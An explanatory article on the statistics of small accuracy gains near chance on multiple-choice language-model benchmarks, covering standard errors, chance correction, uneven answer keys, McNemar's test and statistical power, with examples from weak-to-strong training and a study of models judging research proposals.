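# Measuring small accuracy gains near chance on multiple-choice benchmarks

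## Four-option tests, chance and weak-to-strong training

Researchers often measure what a language model knows with a multiple-choice benchmark, a fixed set of questions that each have a few possible answers. The model's accuracy is the percentage of questions it answers correctly. Most of these tests offer four options, so a model that knows nothing about the subject gets about 25% right by guessing. Many experiments, especially those with small models or very hard questions, produce scores only slightly above that level, and researchers then report improvements of one or two percentage points. Readers need some statistics to judge whether such an improvement is real, and some familiarity with the tests to judge what a real improvement would mean.

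### How a model answers, and why ignorance scores 25%

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) uses these probabilities to score answers to multiple-choice questions. Each prompt contains a question, four options lettered A to D, and then the word "Answer:", often preceded by up to five solved examples. The model's answer is whichever of the four letters it gives the highest probability. If A has a probability of 0.28 and the other three letters each have slightly less, the answer is A, and it counts as much as an A with a probability of 0.99.

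Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *EnsemW2S*, use the text of the options instead of their letters. They compute how likely the model is to produce each option in full, count the most likely one as its answer, and call the resulting score option accuracy. They also report token accuracy, the share of individual answer tokens that the model predicts correctly, which has no floor at 25%. On the same set of science questions, Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters, had a token accuracy of 13% and an option accuracy of 25%.

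Larger models usually write out their reasoning before they answer. With the prompt in EvalScope's *MMLU*, a documentation page for a testing toolkit, the model must think step by step and finish with a line containing only "ANSWER:" and a letter. A program then looks for that line. Epoch AI, a research group that runs many such tests, gives no points for an answer in the wrong format, so some models on its charts score below random guessing. A very low score can therefore reflect bad formatting more than knowledge of the subject.

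The chance level is the expected accuracy of a model with no relevant knowledge, whose choices are unrelated to which option is correct. It is calculated by multiplying how often the model picks each letter by how often that letter is correct, then adding the four products. If each letter is correct on a quarter of the questions, the sum is 25% however the model picks, so a model that guesses at random and a model that always answers C both average 25%. The score on any one test can fall some way above or below this average.

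When the correct answers are unevenly distributed among the four options, a model can score above 25% without any knowledge of the subject. For example, if B is correct on 30% of the questions, a model that always answers B will score 30%.

### The tests

Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018), in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, collected 7,787 science questions from school exams for students aged roughly 8 to 13 and called them the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, or ARC. They then ran two simple programs on the questions. One searched a huge body of web text for sentences that resembled the question together with an option. The other picked the option whose words most often appear near the words of the question. Both fail, for example, when asked which property of a mineral can be identified just by looking at it. The answer is luster, but "mineral" often appears near "hardness", a wrong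 option. The 2,590 questions that both programs got wrong became the Challenge Set, and 1,172 of them form its test portion, ARC-Challenge.

A few ARC questions have three or five options, so the exact chance level is 25.02%. The seven other systems that Clark and colleagues tested in 2018 scored between 20% and 27% on ARC-Challenge, though most of them got around 60% on the easier questions. The best reached 27.11%, with a margin of error of 2.5 points either way, so its score was not distinguishable from random guessing.

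MMLU, the test that Hendrycks and colleagues built, is much larger. It covers 57 subjects, from law to physics. Students gathered the questions from freely available sources such as practice exams. Hendrycks and colleagues report 14,079 test questions, while the version researchers now download has 14,042, by EvalScope's count. The three mathematics subjects that matter for what follows are small, with 378 questions for elementary mathematics, 270 for high school and 100 for college. TensorFlow's dataset catalogue entry for *hendrycks_test* has the same figures for elementary and college mathematics. In 2020 the three smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored between 24.9% and 26.0% on MMLU as a whole, and only the largest, at 43.9%, clearly rose above chance. Crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%.

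GPQA, short for Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A, consists of 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote them so that a web search would not help much. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled non-experts got 34% right, with more than half an hour of web access on average, and people who had or were pursuing a PhD in the field got 65%. Most AI developers report scores on the Diamond subset, the 198 questions that two independent experts both answered correctly and most of the non-experts got wrong.

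Unlike the other benchmarks here, *QuaRTz* has two options per question, so chance is 50%. Tafjord, Gardner and colleagues (2019) asked crowd workers to write questions about how one quantity affects another, such as which of two people is better protected from the sun if one wears a weaker sunscreen. There are 3,864 questions, 784 of them in the test set. Half are "flipped" versions of the other half, with a word such as "more" changed to "less" so that the right answer switches. A model trained on general science questions scored 54.6% on the test set, only a little above chance, but its answers were not random. It got 76.0% of the original questions right and 33.2% of the flipped ones, roughly as expected if it matched words and ignored the direction of the comparison.

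| Test | Options | Test questions | Chance level | Value of one question, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 3 to 5, mostly 4 | 1,172 | 25.02% | 0.09 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 4 | 14,042 | 25% | 0.007 |
| MMLU elementary mathematics | 4 | 378 | 25% | 0.26 |
| MMLU high-school mathematics | 4 | 270 | 25% | 0.37 |
| MMLU college mathematics | 4 | 100 | 25% | 1.0 |
| GPQA, all questions | 4 | 448 | 25% | 0.22 |
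| GPQA Diamond | 4 | 198 | 25% | 0.51 |
| QuaRTz | 2 | 784 | 50% | 0.13 |

### Where near-chance scores still occur

The best current models score far above chance on these tests. On Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard, the top model as of September 1, 2026 was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which answered 189 of the 198 questions correctly (95.45%). Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models because the top scores leave so little room for improvement. LLM Reference, a site that collects test results, lists a score of 96.4% for Google's newer Gemini 4 Argon in October. The lowest score among the 238 models on that list is 25.2%.

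Small models account for many of the remaining scores near chance. Researchers like them because they take little compute to train repeatedly, and because families such as Pythia come in a range of sizes. In the experiments of Agrawal and colleagues, Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M both scored about 24% to 25% on ARC, and training Pythia-160M on the correct answers left it near chance. Larger models can also score near chance. Qwen2.5-7B, with 7 billion parameters, got 23.7% on MMLU's high-school mathematics before any training for the task. It got 54% after training on mathematics questions with correct answers, so the first score almost certainly did not reflect everything the model could do.

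Early checkpoints are another source of near-chance scores. A checkpoint is a copy of a model that its developers save partway through training. Since a network starts from random weights, its first checkpoints score at about chance, and anyone who wants to see when an ability appears has to measure small gains just above that level.

The choice of questions can also lower scores, as it did for ARC-Challenge. Agrawal and colleagues sorted the QuaRTz questions into easy and hard based on Pythia-160M's mistakes. Pythia-160M then scored between 47% and 48% on the hard ones. A score below the 50% chance level is not surprising when the model's own mistakes determine which questions count as hard.

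### Weak-to-strong training

Research on weak-to-strong training produces these low scores by design. Developers currently steer AI systems largely by having people rate a model's outputs, then training the model to favor the outputs they rate highly. This works as long as people can tell a good output from a bad one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a system that writes a million lines of very complicated code, which no human could reliably check for safety. People would then be weak supervisors of something more capable than themselves. Nobody could test this situation directly in 2023, so Burns and colleagues at OpenAI used a small model in place of the human and a large model in place of the superhuman system.

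Their procedure has three steps:

1. Researchers train a small model on questions with true answers. This model is the weak supervisor. It then answers a fresh set of questions, and its answers become labels, mistakes included.
2. They train a larger model on those labels. This model is the strong student.
3. They train another copy of the larger model on the true answers to find out what it can do with good teaching. Its score is the strong ceiling.

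The student might copy its supervisor's mistakes, since training rewards it for matching the supervisor's labels, including the wrong ones. Researchers hope it will do better, because a large model has already learned a great deal from pretraining, and rough labels may be enough to show it which part of that knowledge the task needs.

Burns and colleagues point out two limits of the comparison with humans. Future models may be much better at predicting human errors than today's large models are at predicting small models' errors, which may make human errors easier to imitate. Today's models have also learned from text by capable humans, so the knowledge researchers want to elicit from them may be easier to elicit than superhuman knowledge would be.

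In some experiments, Agrawal and colleagues extend the analogy by training the supervisor only on easy questions and then having it label hard ones, as humans would have to do with problems beyond their ability. Hard questions and weak supervisors both lower scores toward chance. A supervisor with 27% accuracy on a four-option test mislabels nearly three out of four questions.

To compare results across models, Burns and colleagues use the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

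PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

All three quantities are accuracies on the same test. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the student has closed 10 of the 20 points, so the PGR is 0.5. The PGR is 0 if the student only matches its supervisor and 1 if it matches the ceiling. It can also be negative, when the student scores below its supervisor, or exceed 1, when the student beats the ceiling. Burns and colleagues typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks when a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4. They had converted all of these tasks to two-option questions, for which chance is about 50%. The PGR becomes erratic when the supervisor's accuracy is close to the ceiling, as it tends to be near chance.

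Some researchers use ensembles to improve the supervisor before it labels anything. An ensemble combines the answers or probabilities of several models into one. In boosting, which builds an ensemble in rounds, each round trains a new model with more weight on the examples that earlier models got wrong. Agrawal and colleagues run up to five rounds, and many of the gains they report for small models are about a point.

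Suppose a student model scores 27% on a four-option test when trained on labels from a single supervisor, and 28% when trained on labels from an ensemble. The difference is about 12 correct answers out of 1,172 on ARC-Challenge, two out of 198 on GPQA Diamond, and one out of 100 on college mathematics. These scores alone don't show what the student has learned. It may have learned the answers to another 1.3% of the questions, where before it guessed. It may instead have learned to rule out one wrong option on 12% of the questions while still guessing among the other three, which would raise its expected score by the same amount. Or it may have learned nothing more, and the gain may be due to chance.

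## What one score near 25% can tell

Before comparing 27% with 28%, it helps to understand what each score means on its own. Part of any score is luck, and statistics can estimate how much. Using the score to estimate how many questions the model could answer without guessing is harder and requires further assumptions.

### The standard error of a score

A benchmark is a sample of the questions its writers could have asked. If the same specialists wrote another 198 science questions under the same rules, the new set would be slightly easier or harder for a given model, so the same model would score differently. This variation is called question-sampling noise. The standard error of a score is the typical size of its random error.

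Suppose a model would answer a fraction p of all such questions correctly. On one question picked at random it earns 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its average result is p. The result misses that average by 1 − p when the answer is right and by p when it is wrong. The variance, which is the average squared miss, is therefore p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², and this simplifies to p(1 − p). Over n independent questions the variances add up to np(1 − p). Turning the total into an accuracy means dividing it by n, which divides the variance by n². The square root of what remains is the standard error:

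standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a model at chance on ARC-Challenge, the standard error is √(0.25 × 0.75 / 1,172), or 1.3 points. The usual 95% margin is about two standard errors either way, which gives the 2.5-point margin on the 2018 scores. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions. A test would need 7,500 questions to bring it down to half a point, so that a one-point gain over chance would equal two standard errors.

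A researcher can also calculate directly how often a model with no knowledge would score at least as well as the one under test. Such a model gets exactly j of n questions right with probability C(n, j) × 0.25^j × 0.75^(n − j), where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j questions out of n. The exact one-sided binomial test adds up these probabilities from the observed number of correct answers to n. By the usual convention, the score is distinguishable from chance if the sum is at most 5%. Adding them from 0 to the observed number instead identifies scores too low to be plain guessing.

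| Questions | Test of this size | Standard error at 25%, in points | Lowest score distinguishable from chance | Highest score distinguishably below chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | MMLU college mathematics | 4.3 | 33 right (33.0%) | 17 right (17.0%) |
| 198 | GPQA Diamond | 3.1 | 61 right (30.8%) | 39 right (19.7%) |
| 270 | MMLU high-school mathematics | 2.6 | 80 right (29.6%) | 55 right (20.4%) |
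| 378 | MMLU elementary mathematics | 2.2 | 109 right (28.8%) | 80 right (21.2%) |
| 448 | GPQA, all questions | 2.0 | 128 right (28.6%) | 96 right (21.4%) |
| 1,172 | ARC-Challenge | 1.3 | 319 right (27.2%) | 268 right (22.9%) |
| 14,042 | MMLU, all subjects | 0.4 | 3,596 right (25.6%) | 3,425 right (24.4%) |

A score of 27% means different things on tests of different lengths. A model with no knowledge scores at least 27% on a 100-question test 36% of the time. It does so about 6% of the time on ARC-Challenge and practically never on the full MMLU.

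A score below the threshold is only weak evidence that a model has no relevant knowledge. A model whose true accuracy is 27% would pass this test about 13% of the time on GPQA Diamond and about 44% of the time on ARC-Challenge. Most such experiments would therefore fail to detect a small amount of knowledge.

### Error bars on small tests

Papers more often report a score with a confidence interval than with a test against chance. The standard 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results follows a bell-shaped normal curve more closely as their number grows.

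Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Position* that many language-model tests are too small for the standard-error formula. If a model gets 20 out of 20 questions right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, and the confidence interval shrinks to a single point at 100%. If the model gets 19 right, the interval extends past 100%.

Scores nearer the middle have a subtler problem. Nobody knows the true p, so researchers put the observed score into the formula instead, which makes the standard error too small when the score is unluckily low. If a model with a true accuracy of 25% gets 17 out of 100 questions right, the formula gives a standard error of 3.8 points instead of 4.3. The interval then runs from 9.6% to 24.4%, which excludes the true accuracy.

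Bowyer and colleagues measured how often intervals miss by simulating tests with known accuracies. They drew 100 accuracies at random between 0 and 1, generated 200 tests for each at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, and counted the intervals that contained the true value. At 100 questions, intervals that should have contained it 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time, and they did worse on smaller tests. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed answers thousands of times, also contained the true value less often than they should have.

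For a single score they recommend either of two replacements. The Wilson interval contains every value of p compatible with the score, judging each value by its own standard error. For 17 out of 100 it runs from 10.9% to 25.5%, which includes the true 25%. The Bayesian interval starts from the assumption that every accuracy between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After S correct answers out of n, the accuracy has a beta distribution with parameters 1 + S and 1 + n − S, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution.

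The standard interval works better near 25% than its 92.5% average coverage suggests, because that average includes accuracies close to 0 and 1, where the normal curve fits worst. With a true accuracy of 25% and 100 questions, the interval contains the true accuracy 94.6% of the time, lies too low 3.8% of the time, and lies too high 1.6% of the time. A better formula cannot make up for too few questions. The Wilson interval for 27 correct answers out of 100 still runs from 19% to 36%.

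All these calculations assume that the questions are independent. Some reading tests ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated such tests, only a Bayesian method that took the grouping into account had the right coverage at every size. They also point out that a large benchmark often consists of much smaller parts, each of which needs its own error bars. The high-school mathematics part of MMLU, for example, has only 270 questions.

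### From a score to a share of known answers

The know-or-guess model is the simplest account of where a score comes from. It assumes that the test-taker knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses evenly among the four options on the rest:

accuracy = k + (1 − k) / 4

Solving for k gives the chance-corrected score:

k = (accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75

k is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect score. An accuracy of 27% corresponds to a k of about 2.7%. On ARC-Challenge, that would mean knowing 31 answers and guessing the other 1,141, with about 285 of those guesses correct. Nine in ten of the correct answers would therefore be lucky guesses. Higher scores shrink less. The 43.9% that the largest GPT-3 scored on MMLU becomes a k of 25%.

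Because the correction divides by 0.75, it also multiplies the standard error by 4/3. The 95% interval around that 2.7% therefore runs from slightly below zero to about 6%.

The formula depends on three assumptions that real models violate: the test-taker either knows the answer to a question or knows nothing about it, its guesses are unrelated to the right answer, and it never firmly believes something false.

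Partial knowledge is the most obvious violation. A model that rules out one wrong option on 24% of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest also scores 27%, though it never narrows any question down to one answer. Ruling out two wrong options on 8% of the questions gives the same score.

False beliefs have the opposite effect. Suppose a model knows 10% of the answers, is drawn to a particular wrong option on 22% of the questions, and guesses on the remaining 68%. Its expected accuracy is 10% + 68%/4, again 27%. If k is the share of questions whose answers the model knows and m is the share on which false beliefs mislead it, the chance-corrected score equals k − m/3, so it understates what the model knows.

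The 2.7% is therefore best read as a net balance. It is the share of answers that a test-taker who either knows the answer or guesses at random would need to know to get the same score. It helps compare tests with different numbers of options, but it does not measure how many facts a model has learned.

### When the floor is not 25%

The discussion so far assumes that a model with no knowledge of the subject scores 25%. As the earlier example of the letter B showed, an uneven answer key can raise that score if the model favors one letter. Small tests have uneven keys even when their writers assign the letters at random. On a 100-question test with random letters, the most common one is correct on about 30 questions on average. In about 18% of such tests, some letter is correct on 33 or more. A model that always picks that letter would pass the exact test against 25% without any knowledge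 of the subject.

Training can produce such a model. If it only shifts a model's answers toward a letter that is common in the answer key, the score rises by a point or more, but the model has learned only to favor that letter. On a large test with randomly ordered options, correct answers are spread more evenly across the letters, but smaller differences also become detectable. One of the smaller GPT-3 versions scored 26.0% on MMLU, which is above the 25.6% threshold in the table. Its chance-corrected score is 1.3%, which is so small that a slightly uneven answer key could explain it.

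A researcher can check for this by calculating the chance level from how often the model picks each letter and how often each letter is correct. Suppose a model picks A on 70% of questions and each other letter on 10%, while A is correct on 22% and each other letter on 26%. Without any knowledge, it would score 0.7 × 22% + 0.3 × 26%, or 23.2%. The researcher should compare its actual score with 23.2%, not 25%. How strongly real models favor certain positions has to be measured.

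If questions have different numbers of options, the chance level is the average of one divided by each question's number of options. A test with 80 four-option and 20 five-option questions has a chance level of 24%. On ARC-Challenge, the correction to 25% is only 0.02 points, less than a quarter of one question. Unreadable answers can have a larger effect. If a program cannot find an answer letter in 10% of a model's replies and counts them as wrong, guessing on four-option questions scores 22.5% on average.

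The largest shifts come from the way people choose the questions. Suppose researchers keep only the questions that some filter model got wrong. On each of them, the filter model's choice is known to be a wrong option. Another model with similar habits will pick that same option more often than a quarter of the time. If it does so with probability w, and otherwise chooses evenly among the remaining three options, its expected accuracy is

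(1 − w) / 3

When w is 25%, this gives the usual 25%. When w is 40%, it gives 20%, and a model that always picks the same answer as the filter scores zero. The two simple programs used to select ARC-Challenge's questions were filters of this kind, and one of the systems tested in 2018 scored about 20% on it. A stronger model that no longer tends to pick the same answers as the programs can avoid this effect, so the floor on such a test varies by model.

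### Scores reliably below chance

A score of 20% on ARC-Challenge is almost four standard errors below 25%. Blind guessing would hardly ever produce it, so the model's answers must be related to the correct ones. The model may share habits with the filter used to select the questions, have learned misconceptions that the question writers anticipated, or favor a letter that is correct less often than the others. The scoring program may also misread answers or have the key in the wrong order, in which case the model could be very capable.

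On a two-option test, a score below chance is as informative as one equally far above it. For example, reversing the answers of the model that got 33.2% of the flipped QuaRTz questions right would give a score of 66.8%. With four options, a below-chance score helps much less, because knowing that an answer is probably wrong still leaves three others. Someone who avoids the choices of a model with 20% accuracy and picks at random among the other options will score 80% / 3, or 26.7%, on average.

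A small gain can be real and repeatable even if the model has learned no new answers. On questions selected for difficulty, for example, a model can rise from 22% to 25% just because it stops favoring certain wrong options. A chance-corrected score, which rises from −4% to 0 in this case, at least shows that the model has only reached the level of guessing.

### A two-option case: judging research proposals

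In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether leading models can tell better AI safety research proposals from worse ones. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write the proposals and asked ten safety researchers to score them from 1 to 5, discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher was strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points above the other. A model is right if it prefers the proposal that researcher scored higher. Chance is 50%, and Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with that researcher's preference 77% of the time.

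With 92 pairs and two options, the standard error at chance is 5.2 points. By an exact one-sided test, a model is significantly above chance if it gets at least 55 answers right (60%), and significantly below chance if it gets at most 37 right (40%). The 19 models scored between 41% and 60%, so the lowest, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, is not distinguishable from chance.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has the top score, 60%, which Baig and colleagues describe as narrowly above chance. Tossing a coin would score at least that high 3.8% of the time and land at least that far from 50% in either direction 7.6% of the time, so whether the score passes the usual 5% significance threshold depends on whether one counts both directions. The best of 19 independent coin-tossers would get 55 or more right about half the time.

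As a group, the scores look much like coin tosses. They average 52%, and their standard deviation of 5.1 points is almost exactly what question-sampling noise alone would produce. The models' ranking on this test is therefore very weak evidence of which of them judges research better.

The pairs are not independent either. They draw on only 50 proposals, some of which appear in ten pairs, so misjudging one proposal can make a model answer several pairs wrong. This probably makes the true standard error larger than 5.2 points. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, scored 62% when asked for its own opinion instead of a prediction of a researcher's, but its score dropped noticeably once Baig and colleagues removed the pairs containing the most common proposals.

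One part of the test gives better evidence of ability. In 74 of the pairs, the two proposals answer different research questions, and Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 got 69% of these right, or about 51. Random guessing would do that well less than once in a thousand tries. The split is one of several they examined, and the repeated proposals make the calculation less reliable, but the result is hard to explain by luck alone.

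Fable 5 also got only about 4 of the other 18 pairs right (22%), in which both proposals answer the same question. Random guessing would get 4 or fewer right only 1.5% of the time. Baig and colleagues suggest that the models often judged a proposal by how well it answered the question, even though they saw the same instructions as the researchers, which said not to focus on that. When the question was left out of the prompt, the models' accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 points, or about three pairs out of 18. Fable 5's overall 60% thus seems to combine some real ability on most of the pairs with a systematic error on the rest.

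## Comparing two models, several rounds and the best of many

Suppose one model scores 27% on ARC-Challenge and another scores 31%. The four-point difference is statistically significant, even if the two models' scores are uncorrelated. Many readers would think it could easily be luck because the 95% error bars overlap, running from 24.5% to 29.5% for the first model and from 28.4% to 33.6% for the second.

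### Why overlapping error bars are the wrong test

For two error bars to just touch when the models are equally good, one model has to be unlucky by a full margin while the other is lucky by a full margin. Either is rare, and both at once is much rarer. When two errors are independent, their variances add, so the standard error of the difference is

√(SE₁² + SE₂²)

With standard errors of 1.30 and 1.35 points for the two models, this gives a standard error of 1.87 points for the difference, so a difference of 4 points is 2.1 standard errors. If the two models were equally good, a difference at least this big in either direction would occur about 3% of the time. This probability is the two-sided p-value, and by convention a result is significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

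If two scores have the same standard error, a difference of 2.8 standard errors is significant at the 5% level, but their 95% error bars don't separate until the difference reaches 3.9. Requiring the bars to separate is therefore much too strict. *Contrasting Diversity Values* reports simulations in which the 95% intervals of samples from populations with the same mean overlapped 99.5% of the time, whereas a 5% test should find no difference 95% of the time. Intervals of 84% came closest to matching such a test.

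Scientists often assume that two results do not differ significantly if their error bars overlap. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 2* (Nicholls, 2016) describes informal polls in which scientists had to pick, from three pairs of error bars, the pair that showed no significant difference. A large majority wrongly chose a pair whose bars overlapped only partly. If two 95% bars do not overlap, however, the difference is significant.

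### Comparing question by question

Separate error bars are even less suitable when two models answer the same questions, as they usually do. If a test happens to contain many questions that are easy for both models, both scores rise and the difference between them stays the same. Each model's error bar includes this variation even though it doesn't affect the difference.

A paired comparison removes it by looking at one question at a time. Give each question a value of +1 if only the new model gets it right, −1 if only the old model does, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. The average of these values is the gain, δ. The square of each value is 1 for a discordant question and 0 for any other, so the average square is the share of discordant questions, d. The variance of a quantity is its average square minus the square of its average, which here is d − δ². Averaging over n questions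 divides the variance by n:

variance of the paired difference = (d − δ²) / n

The standard error is the square root of this. For small gains, δ² is negligible, so the standard error is close to √(d/n). For a given number of questions, it therefore depends on how often one model is right and the other wrong, whatever their individual accuracies.

If two models each have 25% accuracy and get questions right independently of each other, d is 2 × 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.375. On ARC-Challenge, the standard error of their difference in accuracy is then 1.8 points. The formula for independent scores gives the same value, so pairing doesn't reduce the standard error in this case. If d is only 0.10, the standard error falls to 0.9 points.

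How much pairing helps depends on the correlation r between the two models' right and wrong answers. Near 25% accuracy, d is roughly 0.375 × (1 − r). Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between leading models' results on popular tests, which would give a d of 0.26 to 0.11 at this accuracy. But leading models share much knowledge, and models near chance have little to share. Models near chance mostly get the same questions right when they guess alike, for example because both favor the letter C or because one is a slightly later checkpoint of the other.

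Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives a rule of thumb that the paired difference between two models has about the same standard error as one model's score. Wang compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that the rule holds on many tests. Near chance, it implies a d of about 0.19. Several of Wang's main examples are coding and mathematics tests on which guessing rarely works, so the rule may understate the standard error for four-option scores near 25%. Counting the discordant questions is safest and requires only both models' answers.

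### McNemar's test and the six-question rule

Quinn McNemar's 1947 test compares two paired proportions, such as the accuracies of two models on the same questions. It uses only the discordant questions, which one model gets right and the other gets wrong, because the rest give no evidence about which model is better. If the models are equally good, each discordant question is equally likely to favor either one. The exact version of the test calculates how often fair coin tosses would give a split at least as uneven as the observed one.

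*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) compares two methods on 20 problems. The new method solves 8 that the old one fails, and fails 1 that the old one solves. If the methods were equally good, these nine problems would be like nine coin tosses, with 2⁹ = 512 equally likely outcomes. The new method wins all nine in one outcome and exactly eight in nine outcomes, so the chance of eight or more wins is 10/512. Doubling this, to count equally uneven splits in favor of the old method, gives a p-value of 0.039. The gain of 35 points is therefore just significant at the usual 0.05 level.

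By the same arithmetic, a net gain of fewer than six questions can never reach a two-sided p-value below 0.05, however long the test. A gain of five is most convincing when the new model wins five questions and loses none. The chance of five heads in a row is 1/32, so the two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. If the new model wins six and loses one, or wins 50 and loses 45, the lead is still five but comes from more tosses, which makes it less surprising. Six wins and no losses give a p-value of 2/64, or 0.031.

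Six is enough only if the new model loses nothing that the old one had. The required lead grows with the number of losses:

| Questions lost | Questions won, at least | Net gain | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 0.031 |
| 1 | 8 | 7 | 0.039 |
| 2 | 10 | 8 | 0.039 |
| 5 | 15 | 10 | 0.041 |
| 10 | 23 | 13 | 0.035 |
| 50 | 73 | 23 | 0.047 |
| 100 | 131 | 31 | 0.048 |

Six questions are 0.5 points on ARC-Challenge, 2.2 points on MMLU's high-school mathematics, 3.0 on GPQA Diamond and 6.0 on college mathematics. A two-point gain on any of the last three is fewer than six questions, so a reader can reject a claim that it is significant without seeing the models' answers. On ARC-Challenge, a rise from 27% to 28% is 12 questions. It is significant only if exactly one of the two models is right on at most 30 of the 1,172 questions, with no more than 21 wins and 9 losses. Models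 that guess even partly independently will differ in this way on far more questions.

The limit of six applies to the exact two-sided test. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, consider this test too conservative and prefer the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. With mid-p, five wins and no losses are enough. A one-sided test, which checks only whether the new model is better, also lowers the limit to five. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, use a one-sided test because they are checking only whether compression has made a model worse. Researchers who would also report a loss, or who choose the direction after seeing the scores, need the two-sided test.

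McNemar's test also compares two models, not the methods that produced them. If a researcher trains one model with each method, a significant result shows that one model is better, but another random seed might reverse the order. To compare the methods, the researcher has to repeat the training with different seeds, and the coin-toss argument then applies to the seeds. If the new method wins on all three of three seeds, counting wins alone gives a two-sided p-value of 0.25. It takes six wins out of six to get below 0.05.

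Tests that also use the size of each gain can reach significance sooner, but they rely on a variance estimated from very few numbers. In *When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025), single training runs often showed gains of 0.46 to 2.29 points. On one dataset, a standard unpaired test on three seeds gave p-values of 0.03 and 0.003, while a paired procedure designed to be strict was much more conservative on the same results.

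### How many questions a small gain needs

A significant result is evidence of a difference, but a non-significant result may only mean that the benchmark had too few questions. The power of a comparison is the probability that it will detect a real gain of a given size, and researchers usually aim for 80%.

The size of test this requires follows from the standard error. A measured gain has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant. If the true gain were exactly that large, random error would push the measured gain below the threshold half the time. The true gain has to be another 0.84 standard errors higher for 80% of measurements to clear it, or 2.8 in all. Setting δ equal to 2.8 × √(d/n) and solving for n gives

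n ≈ 7.85 × d / δ²

If two near-chance models err independently, exactly one of them is right on 37.5% of questions (d = 0.375), and detecting a one-point gain takes about 29,000 questions, twice as many as MMLU has. If d is only 0.1, about 7,900 questions are enough. For a given d, halving the gain quadruples the number of questions needed.

Solving for δ instead gives the minimum detectable gain on a test of fixed size, 2.8 × √(d/n):

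| Test | Questions | d = 0.375 | d = 0.20 | d = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU college mathematics | 100 | 17 points | 13 points | 9 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 12 | 8.9 | 6.3 |
| MMLU high-school mathematics | 270 | 10 | 7.6 | 5.4 |
| MMLU elementary mathematics | 378 | 8.8 | 6.4 | 4.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 5.0 | 3.7 | 2.6 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 14,042 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.7 |

The figures for the smallest tests are rough, because the formula relies on the normal curve. Even so, the full MMLU is the only test in the table that can reliably detect a one-point gain, and only if the models agree on more than 80% of the questions.

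More disagreement always makes a given gain harder to detect. *SudoBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents respect limits on what they may do, has 45 paired scenarios in each comparison. Its minimum detectable difference is about 18.5 points if the two conditions disagree on 10 scenarios and 42.4 points if they disagree on all 45. Kübler and colleagues stored part of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's working memory at lower precision and measured a loss of 0.29 points over 20,282 questions. The two versions disagreed on only 4.2% of the questions, so the loss was significant in a one-sided test on all the questions together (p = 0.025).

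Language researchers had long ignored statistical power. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) surveyed the tests of the time, concentrating on GLUE, a collection of language tasks on which new models competed for first place. Typical improvements on its three smallest test sets were well below what the tests could detect. Papers that claimed a new record on MRPC, a set of 1,725 sentence pairs, reported an average gain of 0.63 points, but the estimated minimum detectable gain over the leading model was 1.62 points. Card and colleagues estimated that only 46% of the published comparisons they examined had adequate power.

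These models had accuracies above 90%, which leaves few questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. Two independent models with 92% accuracy differ in this way on 15% of questions, compared with 37.5% for two models at chance. Detecting the same gain near chance therefore takes more than twice as many questions.

Low power also means that significant results tend to exaggerate the true gain. Card and colleagues consider a true two-point gain on 500 questions, with the models disagreeing on 10% of them. The comparison finds a significant difference only about a quarter of the time, and those differences average 1.9 times the true gain. With 2,000 questions, the power is nearly 80% and the significant differences average only 1.1 times the true gain.

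Significant results overstate gains more when accuracy is near chance. If a new method truly gains one point on ARC-Challenge and d is 0.2, a comparison will detect the gain about 12% of the time. The measured gain must be at least 2.6 points to be significant, so every detection will overstate the true gain. If editors or readers consider only significant gains, they will consistently overestimate methods like this one.

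### Miller's recommendations

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) brought these methods together for language-model tests. It recommends reporting a standard error with every score, comparing models by their paired differences, and using power analysis to decide whether a test is worth running. In one example, which assumes a variance of 1/9 per question, a test needs 969 questions to detect a three-point difference with 80% power. The paper suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000. For two independent models near chance, the variance is 0.375, so detecting the same difference would take about 3,300 questions.

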